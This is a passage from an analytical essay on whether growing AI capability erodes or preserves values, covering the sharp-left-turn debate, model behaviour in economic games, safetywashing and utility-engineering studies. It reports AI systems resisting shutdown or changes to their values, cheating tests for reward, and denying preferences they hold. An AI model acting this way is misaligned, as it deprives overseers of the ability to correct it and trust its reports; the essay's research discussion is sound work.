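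His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not make it their goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food. Yet they also became able to land on the moon, although evolution had never selected anyone for rocket engineering.

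Soares thinks abilities spread more easily because a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many tasks. Those lessons are useful for almost any goal, so they don't push the system towards the goals its developers had in mind. They may even push it away from good behaviour, since a system can usually achieve more if nobody shuts it down. He imagines a company that trains an AI to answer moral questions correctly and to let its operators remove it from video games. The AI passes every test, but both kinds of training fail when its abilities increase sharply.

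Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, and the studies of ethicists give this view some support. But he also admits that he expects little further evidence before the sharp left turn, which makes his prediction hard to test in time.

Soares's argument depends on people's basic desires having stayed much the same as their competence grew. Most of the evidence from individuals fits this, because people with more ability or schooling seem to have changed their conduct mainly where it served ends they already had. But the same finding could be reassuring, because if growing ability leaves values intact, a system with good values should keep them as it becomes more capable. Soares's argument therefore also requires the system's values to be wrong or shallow before the leap in capability, as human values were by the standard of reproductive fitness.

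Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI training does not resemble evolution in this respect. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, so only slow changes in genes can improve the next generation. Progress sped up once people could pass knowledge to their children. A human brain that updates twice a second does so about 1.2 billion times in 20 years. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned had survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes.

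Pope argues that AI systems have no similar reserve of wasted learning to unlock, because developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model. He also denies that humans abandoned the goal of their training, since the brain learns from signals such as pleasure and pain, none of which refers to the number of one's descendants. Unlike evolution, developers can reward the conduct they want and intervene when training goes wrong.

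Pope considers learning within a single lifetime a better comparison, though he doesn't claim that it is very informative. On this comparison, studies of upbringing are more relevant than the history of condoms. German children who had spent a year with a mentor were still more prosocial two years later, while Chilean pupils who had competed for university places still rated themselves less helpful four years later. Both good and bad influences seem to have lasted after the original incentives ended. But Soares is worried about what happens when a learner becomes vastly more able, and none of these children had.

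Pope expects alignment methods to keep working through most improvements in AI ability. He lists eight methods and eleven recent technical advances, and does not expect any of the advances to ruin a method, though he still wants researchers to test the combinations. He worries more about systems that keep producing their own training data, because small changes could build up and move the systems away from human values.

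Pope's explanation of the human leap has some gaps. Chimpanzees also learn skills from one another, so culture did not begin with humans. A reader of his essay points out that farming societies later leapt ahead of other human groups, although all of them already had culture. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to his conclusion that we should stop citing evolution altogether once we understand why the human leap happened, because that standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. The objection seems right, but a past case still deserves less weight when we know it had a different cause.

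*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also considers the opposite claim, that alignment will generalise further than capabilities. One reason to believe it is that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. The review suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. If people check a system's work at every stage, they can correct bad conduct early, but a system that learns and acts alone for months could go badly wrong before anyone noticed. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

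### How do people and trained models differ?

People inherit sympathy, shame and a wish for others' approval from ancestors who depended on one another. Someone who learns to reason better already has these motives and can apply the reasoning to them. An AI system might have none of them, so predictions based on human evidence are probably too optimistic in this respect.

The human evidence may be less misleading for language models than for the machines Bostrom described in 2012. He noted that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model is not such a copy, but it learns from human writing, and developers reward it for considerate answers. This training may give it something that works like sympathy, or only the ability to write as if it had sympathy.

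People also differ much less in ability than successive AI models do, which can hide a real trend. Suppose each additional standard deviation of ability raises concern for others by a tenth of a standard deviation. Among people, ability would explain only 1 per cent of the variation in concern, and many studies would miss the effect. If minds varied ten times as widely in ability and other influences stayed the same, ability would explain about half the variation. Relying on the human evidence would therefore make us too pessimistic about AI if greater ability slightly improves values, and too optimistic if it slightly erodes them. Either trend might also change slope or reverse outside the human range.

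Most people live among others of roughly equal power who can punish them. In the repeated games, players benefited from cooperating because their partners could stop cooperating if they didn't, and leaders often enriched themselves when their followers could do nothing about it. Human conduct therefore gives too optimistic a picture of how an AI system would behave if nobody could punish it or switch it off.

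The human evidence may be too pessimistic a guide to AI systems under close supervision. A developer can record everything a model writes, put it through the same temptation a thousand times and retrain it, none of which an employer can do with a clerk. But many copies of one model can run at once, so a flaw that would make one clerk dishonest could make thousands of copies dishonest on the same day.

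The most important difference from humans is probably that a single training process shapes both a model's ability and its values. Teachers can only talk to pupils and set an example, but developers can adjust a model's parameters until its answers change. Deliberate training could therefore achieve more than the weak effects of schools and ethics courses suggest.

Training can also teach values that nobody intended. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes a test, and the model cheats to pass, they have rewarded cheating. This risk is greater for AI systems than the human evidence suggests. Children whose school accidentally rewards cheating already have affections and scruples from home, whereas a model may have no values from outside its training to hold it back.

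Comparing AI models cannot easily show how capability affects values, because developers train both at once. The company with the most capable model may also have spent the most on training it to behave well. A correlation between capability and good conduct would therefore not show that one caused the other, as with education and charity in people.

### Do models that reason cooperate less?

Researchers have begun to test models directly, often with the games they use on people. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play a single round of a four-player public goods game in which each player gave either all of its 100 points or nothing. The model contributed in 96 per cent of trials, but in 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond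 again reduced contributions by 58 per cent.

They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows the results of 100 trials per model in each game.

| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
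| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Li and Shirado see a parallel with Rand, Greene and Nowak's finding that people give on impulse and become greedy when they calculate, but a replication across 21 laboratories did not reproduce it. If reasoning makes models less cooperative, they differ from people in this respect.

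The dictator game is again the best guide to values, because it leaves the least room for confusion. In this game, o1 gave only slightly less than GPT-4o, although it cooperated far less in the other two games. In the other three pairs, the reasoning version gave 22 to 43 per cent less. Reasoning therefore made the models less generous, but they still gave about as much as people do. Christoph Engel's pooled analysis of dictator games (2011) found that people give away about 28 per cent of the money on average.

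The collapse in the prisoner's dilemma may have more to do with recognising the game. The textbook answer is that a rational player defects, and a model that reasons for longer is more likely to reach it, much like the economics students. In one trial, GPT-4o's plan ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", although the instructions had given it no goal. A model could also defect in these single games without harming anyone, because it had no real partner.

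Reasoning also can't be the only cause of the differences in cooperation, since DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, while Claude nearly always cooperated even when it reasoned. How a developer trains a model seems to matter a great deal. Claude is the fairest comparison in the table, because Li and Shirado switched reasoning on and off in one model, whereas o1 and GPT-4o may differ in other ways.

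The reasoning models were not consistently less willing to punish bad behaviour. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98 per cent of trials and the reasoning model o1 did so in 59 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished takers slightly more often than its ordinary model.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These figures appear to be a group's total gain over its starting points, which could be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by contributing less, but the partners then contributed less too. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

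More intelligent students had the opposite effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they cooperated more and their less able partners learned from them. But those students knew that a game would probably continue, while the models learned of each new round only when it came. The models also played in groups of four, where a player can't withhold cooperation from one defector without hurting the other two. The games are too different to show that reasoning has opposite effects in models and people.

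In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, every copy chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Each copy then received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. If all seven join the same group, a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it gives (1.6 ÷ 7). A player earns 52 tokens a round if everybody gives everything and 40 if nobody gives anything.

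| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 |

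People in the experiment that inspired this one gave an average of 18.3 tokens. Every ordinary model gave more than every reasoning model, but among the three versions of o3-mini, those that reasoned longer gave more, which complicates the claim in the paper's title. That trend is uncertain because the high-effort result comes from a single run, as does the result for o1-preview. At high effort, o3-mini also earned the least of all, perhaps because it punished more. Each punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target.

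The models' explanations show why generous conduct can mislead us about a model's values. The model o1-mini wrote that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama, the most generous model, wrote that giving everything would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", and that it hoped others would reward it. If these were its real reasons, Llama was no less selfish than o1-mini and had either made an arithmetic mistake or counted on the rewards. As with confused players in human experiments, better reasoning could then reduce cooperation without changing any values.

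Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues caution against treating the models' behaviour as evidence that they reason morally or have intentions of their own. When the researchers changed the rules and wording for Llama and o1-mini, both models behaved much as before. But all the models in these two studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones, which may play differently.

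### Which measures of good values rise with ability?

Scores on some AI safety tests improve almost automatically as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, much as psychologists derive general intelligence from many tests. It then checked how closely scores on common safety tests followed this capability score across 26 chat models.

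Two popular measures of alignment correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades according to what people tend to prefer, had a correlation of 0.79. Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, had a correlation of 0.62. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the alignment measures were hardly distinct from them.

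People like clever and useful answers, so they will rate a more competent model higher whatever its values are. Customers would also rate Kant's shopkeeper highly, although he is honest only because it is good for business. Ren and colleagues warn that developers could present such scores as progress on safety when they have only built a more capable model, which they call "safetywashing". They recommend that designers of safety tests report how closely the scores correlate with capability.

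Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure values more directly. They gave 23 models many pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome *x* an average value *μ*ₓ and a spread *σ*ₓ, chosen so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* came as close as possible to

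Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If *x* has an average value 1 higher than *y* and the two squared spreads add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. When this formula predicts a model's choices well, the choices are consistent with one another.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. They rarely preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, and the largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Their preferences also became more alike, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. This apparent convergence does not contradict Bostrom's point that models could in principle have almost any goals.

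Consistent preferences can still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranks its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They say the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

The exact ratios deserve some caution, because a modest difference in preference can produce an extreme ratio. The researchers assumed that the value of saving *N* lives rises with the logarithm of *N*, as *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in *b* means that ten lives in one country are valued the same as one life in the other. If *a* is 0.5 for both, the same gap means that a hundred lives are valued the same as one.

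More capable models generally chose against outcomes that would give them coercive power, though there were exceptions. Preference for other kinds of power did not vary with capability. This looks a little like refinement, but the models were only choosing between two sentences, which is not conduct, and more capable models may also be better at predicting which answers people approve of.

More capable models were also less favourable to outcomes in which their preferences, especially strong ones, would change. Bostrom had predicted something like this, arguing that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals because it will do less to achieve them if they change. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become more compassionate, and notes that people often let their goals drift. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results do not show current models actively resisting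 changes to their values. But if models came to resist correction as they grew more capable, developers would lose one of their main advantages over people trying to improve a human adult.

For now, training can still change a model's preferences. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members had profiles based on American census data. The model's political bias fell, even in situations the training had not covered. The experiment measured only the model's preferences, so it does not show whether the model would act differently when working on its own.
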